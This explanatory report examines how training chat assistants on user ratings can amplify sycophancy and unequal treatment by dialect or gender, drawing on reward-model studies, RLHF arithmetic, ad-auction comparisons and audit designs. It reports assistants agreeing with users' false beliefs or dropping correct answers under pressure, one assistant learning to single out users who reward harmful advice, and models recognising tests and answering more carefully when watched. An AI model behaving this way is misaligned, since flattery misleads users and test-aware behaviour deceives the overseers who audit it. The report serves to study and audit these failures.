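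The scores show no clear trend. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the difference was within the margin of error. The test isn't very sensitive, though. If each request counted as a single yes-or-no result, a model's score would have to rise by roughly a third for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

The results for the faster Instant models are more relevant to user feedback, because OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3 Instant as reflecting it. OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. Whatever OpenAI did with the feedback, it didn't cause a large rise in gender stereotyping on this test. But this is weak evidence about training on user ratings, since it is unclear whether OpenAI trained the model that way.

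A fixed set of requests may also miss new problems. These requests exposed stereotypes in GPT-4o-mini, and a later model could improve on them while picking up other stereotypes that appear only in its responses to different requests. The test covers only gender, so it can't update the 2024 results on race. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6 but published the scores only in a chart and drew no conclusion from them.

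### Reward models and African American Language

A user can decline to give a name or turn off an assistant's memory, but hiding a dialect is harder. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. For example, a speaker may leave out "is" where standard American English requires it.

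In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model scores two answers to a request and should score the better one higher. They then used software to rewrite each request and both answers in AAL. The software applied ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules, which AAL speakers had helped to check.

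All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often when the text was in African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The average drop was 4 points, or roughly 74 of the 1,843 comparisons.

Some of the new mistakes were serious. One reward model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred an answer that gave a number when the request was in AAL ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"). Another model switched the other way on a question about where to have a sick dog put down. It preferred a sympathetic answer that recommended a vet when the question was in standard English, but a flat refusal when it was in AAL.

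An assistant trained with these reward models would get less reliable guidance about AAL. That would be unfair to people who speak it, but it wouldn't necessarily be stereotyping, because the errors might not follow any stereotype. The test also differs from real use, since both the request and the answers were in AAL, whereas assistants usually reply in standard English even when the user writes in another dialect.

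Mire and colleagues also tested how the dialect of the assistant's answer affected its score from the reward models. When the request was in AAL, all 17 models gave higher scores on average to answers in standard English. The gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 in Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by a measure of spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The models also scored standard English answers higher when the request was in standard English, so they weren't simply rewarding answers that matched the user's dialect.

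Training on those scores would push an assistant towards standard English with everybody. Mire and colleagues see this as a harm because it treats white speech as the default. Both groups would get the same kind of answer, however, so it isn't stereotyping in the sense of the Ashley and Brian example. An assistant that switched to AAL whenever it guessed a user was Black might offend more people. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less desirable and less trustworthy than a standard English one.

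The software's translations may explain part of the preference. People who checked the pronunciation rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so a reward model might have given lower scores to awkward writing, whatever its dialect.

Mire and colleagues tried to address this by having reward models score 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAL significantly higher, and two showed no clear difference. But tweets don't answer a request, so the researchers had to leave the request blank, and it is unclear how that affects a reward model's scores. The results on human-written texts make a general bias against AAL look less certain but don't rule it out.

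### A bias that changes direction

A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found smaller and less consistent preferences. It tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard English and AAL, which Yang calls African American Vernacular English. Each problem had the same correct answer in both versions, so only the user's wording differed.

Eight of the ten models gave the two versions significantly different average scores, but which version scored higher depended on the subject. The table shows the average score for standard English minus the average score for AAL, across all ten models.

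| Type of problem | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The maths result could be due to chance. The others were statistically significant but small, with a Cohen's d of 0.25 at most.

The direction of the preference also changed with instruction tuning, in which a developer trains a model to follow requests. A reward model from the research institute AI2, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, favoured standard English by 0.41 points. After instruction tuning, it favoured AAL by 0.19 points. Yang concludes that reward models are too inconsistent to correct the disadvantages that AAL speakers face from earlier stages of training.

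When Yang asked the reward models to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, however, words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than words found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". This suggests that the models don't simply penalise dialect vocabulary. But the words also differ in meaning, which may explain the scores, since "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question.

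The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mire and colleagues found their strongest effects when they changed the dialect of the assistant's answer, while Yang changed only the dialect of the user's question. Reward models may favor standard English in the assistant's answers and be much less sensitive to how the user writes.

Yang's results are also weaker evidence of what an assistant would learn. If a model scores every answer to an AAL question slightly lower, the same answer still scores best, just as it would with Ashley's generous ratings. To detect stereotyping, Yang would have needed to score at least two different answers to the same question in each dialect and see whether the better-scoring one changed. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues comes closer to this, but it also changed the wording of the answers.

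### What a model can infer from dialect

Assistants can detect dialect without being told a user's race. Yang recorded the internal activity of nine small open models just before they answered a question, and trained a simple classifier to guess from it whether the question was in AAL. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time for every model. Meta's Special Ad Audiences could reproduce skew by sex without data on sex, and an assistant that is never told a user's race similarly has plenty of information with which to reproduce skew by race.

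Having the information doesn't mean that a model uses it to stereotype people. But Yang found that models' accuracy on reasoning problems was 3.09 percentage points lower in AAL than in standard English. Adding typing errors to the standard English version, or translating it into another language, lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points.

Some of this disadvantage exists before a model has learned from any ratings, though ratings could later increase or reduce it. Yang measured how well nine base models could predict each version of the problems. All nine did worse on AAL, giving each correct next piece of text, on average, about 57% of the probability they gave in standard English.

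Feedback training may also remove overt prejudice and leave covert prejudice. Mire and colleagues, like Yang, cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues on models that make prejudiced decisions about people based on their dialect. If training on preferences leaves this prejudice in place, an assistant that rarely stereotypes on a name test may still treat people unequally when it infers who they are from the way they write.

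Research on user profiles leaves a similar gap. The Meta team found that a profile in an assistant's memory can make the assistant agree more with the user, but did not compare groups by sex or race. The effect could therefore be the same for every group.

### Whose ratings count

A reward model can learn a group's preferences only if people in that group give feedback. Mire and colleagues note that developers publish little about the annotators behind most preference datasets, and cite research suggesting that these annotators don't represent the people who use chatbots. They also found that the datasets behind the reward models contained little African American Language, which may help explain why the models judged it less accurately.

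Some annotators may also react badly to the dialect itself. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research in which tweets in AAL were more likely to be labelled offensive, and suggest that annotators could judge an assistant's answers the same way.

User ratings could be more representative, since anyone can tap a thumbs-up, but the people who do may be unusual. Few messages from Meta's assistant received a Love reaction, and Han and colleagues did not report who gave those reactions. No developer appears to have published a breakdown of its user ratings by sex, race or dialect.

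Small differences in how often people react can leave a minority with little influence. If a group makes up 5% of users and reacts half as often as everyone else, it will supply only about 2.6% of reactions. A reward model trained on these reactions would mostly learn what the majority likes.

The assistant will probably treat everyone like a member of the majority. This problem is different from stereotyping, and fixing it could make stereotyping easier. With more ratings from an underrepresented group, a reward model can learn what people in that group prefer, but it can also learn to predict their preferences from a name or a turn of phrase. The assistant might then give a woman who wants to be an engineer the answer that other women have tended to like. A developer who collects more diverse feedback still needs to check whether the assistant gives different answers to identical requests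 from different users.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have measured stereotyping in an assistant before and after training on user ratings. OpenAI's 2024 audit measured the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Ryan and colleagues (2024) in which training on preferences affected several global dialects of English unequally, but that study didn't test ratings from ordinary users. Neither dialect study trained an assistant, and Yang acknowledges that the experiments therefore can't identify when a disparity arises.

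Han and colleagues came closest to having the right materials to test for this stereotyping, since their three assistants differed only in the weight given to Love reactions. To run the test, they would have needed to send all three the same requests under different user names and in different dialects.

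## How a small difference in reactions grows, and where the comparison with ads fails

Without that experiment, nobody can say how much user ratings change an assistant's treatment of different people. But the two examples below, one for ads and one for assistants, use invented numbers to show how a slight preference could have a large effect.

### A rival ad between two predictions

Suppose an employer offers $10 a click, and the platform predicts that 1.1% of men and 1.0% of women who see the ad will click it. Ignoring ad quality, the employer's bid is worth $10 × 0.011 = $0.110 per view for men and $0.100 for women. If the best rival bid is worth $0.105 per view for everyone, the employer's ad wins every auction for men and none for women.

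The ad worth more wins the auction, however small the difference. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg, 2022) gives a similar example with two users, Alice and Bob. An employment agency values Bob slightly more than Alice, and an online shop values Alice slightly more than Bob. If the highest bid wins, Alice and Bob can see entirely different ads.

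Real auctions are less extreme because the best rival keeps changing. If the best rival's value were equally likely to fall anywhere between $0.08 and $0.13, the employer's ad would win 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. Ali and colleagues note that platforms also sometimes pass over an advertiser whose ad the user has just seen, and may spread a budget over time. The gap between 60% and 40% is still much larger than the difference in clicks that caused it.

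The formula doesn't skew delivery by gender if the predicted click rates for men and women are equal. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes how LinkedIn uses the same calculation, ranking ads by bid × click rate × 1,000, the value of a thousand views. Yet Imana and colleagues found almost no gender skew in LinkedIn's job ads, perhaps because LinkedIn predicted similar click rates for men and women.

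### Raters who prefer agreement 55% of the time

In the second example, a user states a false belief, and the assistant can either agree or correct it. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a higher score by

gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20,

where ln is the natural logarithm. So far nothing has grown, because a gap of 0.20 simply reproduces the 55%. The growth comes from reinforcement learning.

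Let k be the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (It equals 1/β in the notation of Shapira and colleagues, although many other researchers write k itself as β.) If training reached the exact optimum, the assistant's behaviour would be

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / k) / Z.

Here P₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to request x, P(y | x) is the trained model's probability, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The expression exp(t) means e to the power t, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. With only two answers, Z cancels out:

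odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(gap / k).

If the starting model agrees half the time, its odds of agreeing are 1. With k = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, so the assistant agrees 88% of the time. With k = 0.05, the multiplier is about 55 and the assistant agrees 98% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the raters.

| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | Agreement after training, k = 0.1 | Agreement after training, k = 0.05 |
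|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 59% | 97% | 99.9% |

Dividing the gap by 0.1 is equivalent to raising the raters' odds to the tenth power. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people preferred one of two answers, a weight of 0.1 would lead the assistant to give that answer 99.9999% of the time. With no penalty, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, the optimum is always to give the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. The assistant would then behave like the auction with a fixed rival.

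### Where the starting odds come from

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a lopsided start tends to persist because training multiplies the starting odds. With the same raters and k = 0.1, an assistant that initially agreed 1% of the time would end up at only 7%, while one that started at 90% would reach almost 99%.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used 13 versions of open models to measure at which stage of training two kinds of sycophancy begin, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. A claim placed in the question already influenced every base model, and a claim from a professor had more influence than one from an unreliable source. But the base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than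 its base model.

The type of objection affects whether a model gives way. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave way to objections that escalated to arguments and citations. Ratings may therefore amplify some habits that a model learned from ordinary text, while other habits come mainly from later training.

### Disagreement about the same request

The 88% result requires raters to disagree about the same request. If all raters preferred agreement on 55% of requests and correction on the other 45%, a reward model that could tell these requests apart would teach the assistant to agree on about 55% of them, with little amplification. An overall preference for agreement, such as the one reported in Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore can't simply go into the formula.

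For each request containing a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeable answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of requests.

They then had a model write several answers to each request and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the requests where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had scored higher. This supports the predicted mechanism, but it also means stronger optimisation would reduce sycophancy on most of these requests.

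### Adding a reward that penalises agreement

Assistants usually train on several rewards, so a preference for agreement may face opposition. Let A(x, y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The developer could train on

total reward = u × r(x, y) − v × A(x, y),

where u is the weight on the raters' preferences and v is the weight on the penalty for agreement. The agreeable answer now leads by 0.20u − v.

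With u = 1, v = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the agreeable answer is 0.10 points behind, and an assistant that started with even odds would agree only 27% of the time. If the developer doubles u to 2, the agreeable answer leads by 0.10 points and the assistant agrees 73% of the time, because the unchanged penalty no longer outweighs the raters' preference. OpenAI described this kind of reversal when it explained that the changes in its April 2025 update had weakened the main reward's ability to limit sycophancy.

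Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. When u = 1, that penalty is 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. The penalty would return the assistant to its original 50% rate of agreement but would not remove the sycophancy it started with. It must also apply only when the user is wrong. Software has to detect the agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

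A developer can also change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers produced more truthful results with this input than with the original.

Meta's bid adjustments play a similar role for skewed ads. In the ad example, raising the bid for women by 6% would be just enough to beat the rival.

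### Less extreme ways to choose

Developers could also stop a small lead from deciding almost every outcome. Chawla and colleagues discuss auctions in which an ad's chance of appearing is proportional to its value. In the simplest version, the employer's ad would appear in 51% of the auctions for men and 49% of those for women. The drawback is that less valuable ads sometimes win.

Slocum and colleagues propose something similar for assistants. The usual penalty both keeps the assistant close to its starting model and controls how varied its answers are. They split this penalty into two parts, so a developer can keep answers varied without changing how closely the assistant follows the starting model. At one setting, an assistant with a neutral starting point would give each answer about as often as people prefer it.

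Giving each answer as often as raters prefer it may suit questions on which people reasonably differ, but it works badly for facts. If 55% of raters prefer to see a false belief confirmed, the assistant would confirm it 55% of the time.

### Ads compete for people, answers compete for requests

Ad delivery also involves a scarcity that chat does not. An employer has a limited budget and each ad slot holds one ad, so the platform has to decide who sees the job. An assistant answers everyone who asks, and flattering one user takes nothing away from another. This removes one reason for unequal treatment and means that flattery can increase for everyone at once.

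Prices can also skew who sees an ad, even when predicted clicks don't differ. Ali and colleagues found that changing only the budget altered the share of men in an ad's audience. Assistant training has no similar effect, because nobody bids to answer a particular user. This makes unequal treatment less likely in assistants than in ads.

### What the reward model knows about the user

An ad platform predicts each user's reaction separately, whereas a reward model shared by all users may have no information about the person beyond the conversation. This lack of information can prevent unequal treatment, but not flattering answers that most people like.

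The same ratings could cause no drift or very unequal treatment, depending on whether the reward model can tell groups of users apart. Suppose 55% of ratings from one half of users favour agreement, compared with 45% from the other half. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it learns no preference, because the ratings are evenly split overall. If it can, then with k = 0.1 and even starting odds, the assistant would learn to agree with the first group 88% of the time and the second group 12% of the time.

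Conversations often contain enough clues for a model to tell different kinds of users apart. Small open models can recognise African American Language almost perfectly, and the assistant trained by Williams and Carroll's team learned to identify the users who rewarded harmful advice. Using one reward model for all users therefore offers limited protection against the assistant treating them differently.

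It is less clear whether men and women react differently to flattery. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites earlier research in which women often rated flattering feedback more highly than men did. Cheng and colleagues found that gender was related to how people judged AI models, but neither gender nor any other trait they tested significantly changed the effect of sycophancy. This suggests that assistants trained on user feedback would flatter users uniformly, though the experiments could have missed a small difference.

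A small difference in preferences could still grow. If women preferred the agreeable answer 56% of the time and men 54%, an assistant with the same settings that recognised their sex would agree with women 92% of the time and men 83%.

A penalty for agreement could widen this gap. If the developer subtracted 0.20 from the score of every agreeable answer, the assistant would agree with women 60% of the time and men 40%. Average agreement would fall from about 88% to 50%, but the gap would grow from 9 points to 20. Before the penalty, agreement with both groups was close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

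Extra rewards can make uniform flattery less likely without making treatment more equal. To prevent unequal treatment, at least one reward has to discourage it directly.

### Training falls short of the optimum, but its effects can spread

An ad auction applies its rule in full each time a slot opens, but training only approaches its optimum, so the 88% and 98% figures probably overstate what would happen. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often models gave a preferred answer a higher probability than a rejected one. Many leading models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of what perfect training would have achieved.

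The study also found that *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, rarely reversed the order in which a model ranked two answers. An assistant that already favours correcting the user may therefore keep doing so, even if raters slightly prefer agreement. Incomplete training makes both uniform flattery and unequal treatment less severe than the formula predicts.

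An ad auction decides where to show one ad, whereas training an assistant on one set of rated answers can also change how it responds to very different requests, even if nobody rated those responses.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the open model OLMo 3. Its developers made many of their comparisons by treating a large model's answers as preferred and a small model's as rejected. OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

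The comparisons did not appear to teach sycophancy. Only about 6% of the preferred answers, and about the same share of the rejected ones, agreed with a stance in the user's request. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. A calculation based on those choices would have predicted less sycophancy, not more.

The more likely explanation is a difference between the two models that wrote the answers. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer. After training only on comparisons between their answers, OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers 35% of the time, but swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the trained model's sycophancy well.

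The size of the increase depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues tested the same stage of OLMo 3's training with maths and medical questions and found a rise of only 3.3 points. Neither result shows what effect ordinary users' ratings would have, because AI models generated the comparisons. But Blank and colleagues show that an assistant can become more sycophantic even when its preference data doesn't favour agreement. The mechanism isn't specific to any group of users, so it is more likely to produce uniform flattery than unequal treatment.

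An assistant that knows little about its users is therefore more likely to fail by flattering everyone than by treating groups unequally. Unequal treatment becomes more likely if groups react differently and the assistant can tell them apart. Memory and user profiles increase that risk because they give the assistant some of the personal information that ad platforms use.

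## Which audits would detect drift

Most audits can show that an assistant's behaviour changed, but few can show that training on a particular signal caused the change. The table compares six methods, several of which have counterparts in ad audits.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with and without the user signal | Whether the signal caused a change | Behaviour that nobody measured | Developers, or outsiders with an open model and some ratings |
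| Score matched answers with the reward model | What training would reward | What the assistant actually learns | Developers, or anyone if the reward model is public |
| Change only a name, dialect or stated opinion | Unequal or sycophantic answers | The cause, and differences in what groups ask | Anyone who can use the assistant |
| Separate true claims from false ones | Inappropriate agreement | Questions with no agreed answer | Anyone with a standard for the right answer |
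| Break results down by type of user | Harm to a small group | Groups that nobody examined | Developers, or outsiders with simulated users |
| Follow real users over time | Harm in ordinary use | The cause, and people who don't volunteer | Developers, or outsiders with volunteers |

### Training with and without the signal

The only direct way to test cause is to train two assistants that differ only in whether their training uses user feedback, then give both the same requests. It is even better to train several assistants with different weights on user feedback, as Han and colleagues did with Love reactions, because a behaviour is unlikely to increase steadily with the weight by chance.

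The developer doesn't have to repeat all of the training, because both versions can start from the same copy of the model, saved just before reinforcement learning. The developer should test the signal alone, and should also test the full set of changes planned for release with the signal removed, because OpenAI believed that its April 2025 changes caused harm in combination.

This comparison can also reveal effects that nobody could predict from the ratings. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on preference comparisons that didn't favour agreement, so an auditor who read only those comparisons would have expected no problem.

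The number of answers an auditor needs depends on the size of the change. If the rate of inappropriate agreement is p₁ in one version and p₂ in the other, the number needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the risk of a false alarm when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

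| Change to detect | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate agreement, 34% to 44% | About 370 |
| Inappropriate agreement, 34% to 36% | About 8,900 |
| Harmful stereotypes, 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A test with a few hundred questions can catch a large jump in sycophancy but will usually miss a two-point rise. Small rises matter because they can add up over many updates. Detecting that a very rare stereotype has become twice as frequent takes even more answers, because most answers contain no stereotype.

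The formula assumes that the answers are independent. An auditor who asks 89 questions 100 times each will have 8,900 answers but will learn little about how the assistant handles other questions.

Training also involves chance, so two runs with identical settings can produce slightly different assistants. If such runs typically differ by two points, a two-point gap between a version trained on thumbs-up ratings and one trained without them is not evidence that the ratings had an effect. The developer would have to train each version several times, because collecting more answers from the same two assistants only measures those two more precisely.

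Outsiders can run these experiments on small open models, but a commercial assistant has different rewards that may counteract or amplify the user signal.

### Why an ordinary A/B test is not enough

Random assignment in an A/B test lets developers attribute a difference in results to the new version, but the test can't detect flattery if they score it with the same ratings they used in training.

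Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 12% of answers that confirm a false belief and 10% of answers that correct one. If an update raises the share of false beliefs that the assistant confirms from 34% to 60%, the thumbs-up rate across both kinds of answer rises from about 10.7% to 11.2%. This looks the same as a rise caused by better answers. Adding more users to the test would only make the company more confident that the update was an improvement.

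Counting return visits doesn't solve the problem, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more willing to use the agreeable AI again. Developers could keep the random assignment and have graders check a sample of answers from both versions for inappropriate agreement, without knowing which version wrote each answer. To isolate the effect of user ratings, the two versions would also have to differ only in whether they had trained on those ratings.

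### Testing the reward model before training

A developer can look for problems before training the assistant. The 2019 Facebook audit used nearly transparent pictures to show how the platform's software judged an image when users had nothing to react to. Scoring prepared answers with a reward model similarly exposes the model's preferences without involving users.

The auditor writes pairs of answers that are as alike as possible except for one feature. For example, one answer might confirm a user's false belief and the other correct it, while both have the same length, tone and level of detail. The auditor then checks which kind of answer tends to score higher.

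This test could have caught Meta's farewell problem, but only if the researchers had thought to test farewells. They could have taken ordinary mid-conversation replies, added "bye, have a wonderful day" to a copy of each, and checked whether P[Love] scored the copies higher.

To test for stereotyping, an auditor needs four scores for each request, one for each of two answers under each of two names, as in the example of Ashley and Brian.

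Reward-model scores can take any value, so they carry more information than yes-or-no judgements and the test needs fewer examples. It needs about (2.8/d)² pairs, where d is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Detecting a small difference of d = 0.2 takes about 200 pairs.

Shapira and colleagues found that agreement scored higher on some requests and correction on others. The average can hide this split, so an auditor should also report how often the agreeable answer scores higher. The test also can't show which answers an assistant will discover during training. A high score does little harm if the assistant would never write that answer, and the test may omit an odd phrase that scores higher than any answer it includes.

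Researchers have run tests like these on public reward models, but outsiders can't query the ones that commercial developers keep private. A developer could repeat the test before every training run because it takes little compute.

### Changing one detail of a request

Anyone who can use an assistant can send it two requests that differ only in the user's name, dialect or stated opinion. The main difficulty is telling whether the answers differ because of that detail or because of ordinary randomness.

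To account for random variation, OpenAI's name test in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* measures harmful stereotypes as a net rate. If ChatGPT advises Mary to be a nurse and John to be a doctor, the pair counts as a stereotype and raises the rate, while the opposite advice lowers it. Random variation should produce both kinds of pair equally often, so it cancels out on average.

But cancelling the randomness makes the test less sensitive. If a model's pairs of answers fit a stereotype 0.5% of the time and reverse it 0.4% of the time, the net rate is 0.1%. If the stereotyped share then rises to 0.6%, the net rate doubles to 0.2%. An auditor would need about 149,000 pairs from each version to detect this reliably, more than six times the 23,500 needed to detect the same rise in the net rate if there were no reversals.

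An audit's result can also depend on how its prompts are worded. OpenAI's researchers tried a request about "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering projects varied with the user's name, but when they changed "5" to "some" in the request, the mix was the same for both names tested. An auditor who tried only one wording could have found either a stereotype or nothing.

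The method works best on the first message of a conversation. If changing the name changes the first answer, a real user might have replied differently, so the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. OpenAI also notes that swapping names can't capture differences in what groups ask about or how they write. Changing the dialect captures some of the differences in how they write, but only if the rewritten requests sound natural.

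An auditor can measure sycophancy by changing the opinion stated in the request. Batzner and colleagues identify weaknesses in the common ways of doing this. Giving the user a persona may make it hard to tell sycophancy from legitimate personalisation. If the assistant changes a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", the change may reflect general unreliability instead of sycophancy. Comparing each answer with the answer to a neutral version of the question helps with the second problem, because it shows how the assistant responds without pressure.

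Models can also recognize artificial questions as tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested as one limit of checking only a finished model. If an assistant corrects users more carefully when a message looks like a test, the measured rate of sycophancy will be too low. Requests adapted from real conversations reduce this risk.

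An outsider who sends the same requests before and after an update can learn whether the assistant changed, but not why. The outsider has to start early, since a company may withdraw the old version. OpenAI's name test used chats that outsiders can't obtain, but the company published how its models receive users' custom instructions so that researchers could run similar tests.

### Counting agreement only when the user is wrong

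An auditor of sycophancy needs to control for whether the user is right, much as Imana and colleagues controlled for job qualifications.

Suppose an assistant agrees with 90% of valid claims and 35% of invalid ones. If 60% of users' claims are valid, it agrees 68% of the time overall. If the share of valid claims rises to 70%, overall agreement rises to 73.5%, although the assistant hasn't changed. An auditor who looked only at overall agreement would wrongly report drift.

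The simplest control is to pair a true claim with a false one on the same subject, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and report agreement with true and false claims separately. If a developer reduced inappropriate agreement by making the assistant contradict everybody, agreement with the true claims would fall too.

In real conversations, a grader has to judge each claim, and grading mistakes make a change harder to detect. If the grader misjudges 8% of answers in each direction, a true rise from 34% to 36% will appear as a rise of only about 1.7 points. The auditor would then need about 13,000 answers from each version instead of 8,900. The errors could be worse if the grader tends to side with the user.

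Any competent outsider can check simple factual claims, such as which city is a country's capital. Moral and personal questions are harder to audit because the auditor must first decide what counts as a good answer, much as the ad auditors had to decide whether interest in a job was a legitimate reason to show someone the ad. A separate category for contested claims, like the one in Meta's grader, at least keeps disagreements over such answers out of the main result.

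### Looking beyond the average

Harm confined to 2% of users can raise the average rate of harmful answers by at most two percentage points. Suppose an update raises the rate from 5% to 55% for 2% of users and leaves everyone else at 5%. The overall rate rises from 5% to 6%, and detecting that takes about 8,200 answers from each version. If the auditor sampled only the affected group, 20 answers from each version would be plenty, since about one would be harmful before the update and 11 after it.

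An auditor who doesn't know who is in the group can still detect the drift by looking at several conversations per user. With ten conversations each, about 0.1% of users would have received at least four harmful answers before the update and about 1.9% after it, even though the average rate of harmful answers barely moved.

Only the developer has enough real conversations to audit a whole product for drift. Outsiders can simulate different types of user, such as people with an eating disorder or a gambling problem, but they will detect drift only in the groups they thought to simulate.

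Checking many groups also produces false alarms. The Bonferroni correction would limit these, but with 100 comparisons, each comparison would need about 2.4 times as many answers. Alternatively, the auditor can search for affected groups in half of the data and test only those groups in the other half.

### Following real users

All the methods so far can miss what happens to a person who uses a system for months. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) followed real people to find out who saw the worst ads.

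The researchers enrolled 184 US Facebook users, each for three months, and analysed the 132 who contributed at least 30 ads. A browser extension recorded the ads in their news feeds and Facebook's explanation of how each advertiser chose its audience. It collected 88,509 different ads between November 2021 and September 2022. The researchers and two trained students then classified 32,587 of them by hand.

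Participants also filled in monthly surveys about ads they had seen. They disliked 29% of neutral ads but 44–50% of the ads in four categories, which the researchers therefore called problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads for things Facebook appeared to prohibit, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss.

Problematic ads made up 10% of what the median participant saw, but some participants saw more than three times that share. Deceptive ads were particularly concentrated, with 36 people receiving 80% of their appearances. Heavy Facebook users see more ads of every kind, so neutral ads serve as a baseline, and it took 60 people to account for 80% of neutral ad appearances.

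The share of problematic ads was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones. To check whether this was because advertisers had targeted older people, the researchers separately analyzed the ads open to every adult in the US, about a fifth of the total. Among these untargeted ads, the gap was 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 13). Black participants saw more clickbait overall, but not significantly more among the untargeted ads, which suggests that advertisers' targeting contributed to that gap.

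Ali and Goetzen's team concluded that Facebook's delivery system caused some of the skew. This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't see advertisers' budgets, and the 2019 audit had shown that budget alone can affect who sees an ad. Some results also depend on few people. Hispanic participants saw more deceptive ads among the untargeted ones, but there were only 16 of these participants, and the researchers tested 36 combinations of group and ad category. About two of those combinations would pass a 5% threshold by chance if there were no real differences.

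The study covered only desktop ads. Because it pooled each person's ads over the three months, it is a good model for finding out who receives the worst treatment, but an audit of drift would also have to compare the same people's experience before and after an update.

For a chat assistant, volunteers could install a similar extension and donate their conversations. These would capture the effects of memory and long relationships, which a set of prepared questions can only imitate. The conversations alone wouldn't show why the assistant's replies changed, since people's lives and requests also change. With the developer's help, the auditor could have both versions of the assistant answer the same donated messages, as OpenAI's researchers have done by having a new model respond to past ChatGPT conversations.

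Recruiting a panel would be difficult. A panel of 132 people would include only two or three from a 2% minority, and an auditor would need nearly 800 people for a 95% chance of including at least ten. Conversations are also much more private than ads. People who depend on an assistant for emotional support may be the least willing to share them, so the panel could miss those most at risk.

### What outsiders can reach

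Outsiders can query a released assistant, buy ads, recruit volunteers and experiment on open models. They can't see a commercial reward model, the weights on its different rewards, the user ratings behind it or the versions saved during training. So they can measure sycophancy and stereotyping in a commercial assistant but can't usually trace either to user feedback.

Imana and colleagues designed their job-ad audit to need only the access an ordinary advertiser has, because they thought society shouldn't depend only on regulators and on companies policing themselves. They also recommended changes that would make outside audits of ad platforms easier and more accurate.

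One option is a platform-supported audit, in which an outsider designs a test and the company runs it. For an assistant, the outsider could supply a few hundred matched pairs of answers, and the company could return the average difference in score for each of its rewards. The reward model and users' conversations would stay private. The outsider would still have to trust the company's figures, just as Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic but had to trust the totals behind it. An on-site inspector could verify that the company used the right reward model.

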